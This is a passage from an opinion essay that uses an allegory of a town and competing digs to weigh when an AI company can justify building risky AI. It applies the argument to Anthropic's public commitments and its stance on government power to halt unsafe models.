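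Now suppose that the third company is making a fortune from the dig. Its engineers sincerely believe that the others would never stop, but they would lose a great deal if they were wrong. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, recommends relying on principles in such situations instead of simply choosing whatever seems likely to have the best consequences. He points out that there were plausible arguments for joining the Manhattan Project and for using the bomb on Japan, each time as a lesser horror that would prevent a greater one. People who reason this way may be mistaken about the world or under pressure they do not notice.

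The third company can therefore defend digging for a while if its presence lowers the danger and the town cannot halt the others. It would also have to state the odds plainly, help the town gain the power to close every dig, and obey if the town used that power. Being safer than the rest is a much weaker excuse if the company resists being stopped along with them.

Anthropic meets some of these conditions. It has published more about the danger than most of its rivals, and Amodei has asked for the government to have the power to block unsafe models. But the company's October draft would have made that power hard to use, and nobody has shown that Anthropic's presence in the industry has lowered the overall risk. Amodei's promise to stop building AI if he no longer believes it can be done safely is welcome, but it leaves Anthropic to decide on everyone else's behalf when the danger is too great.
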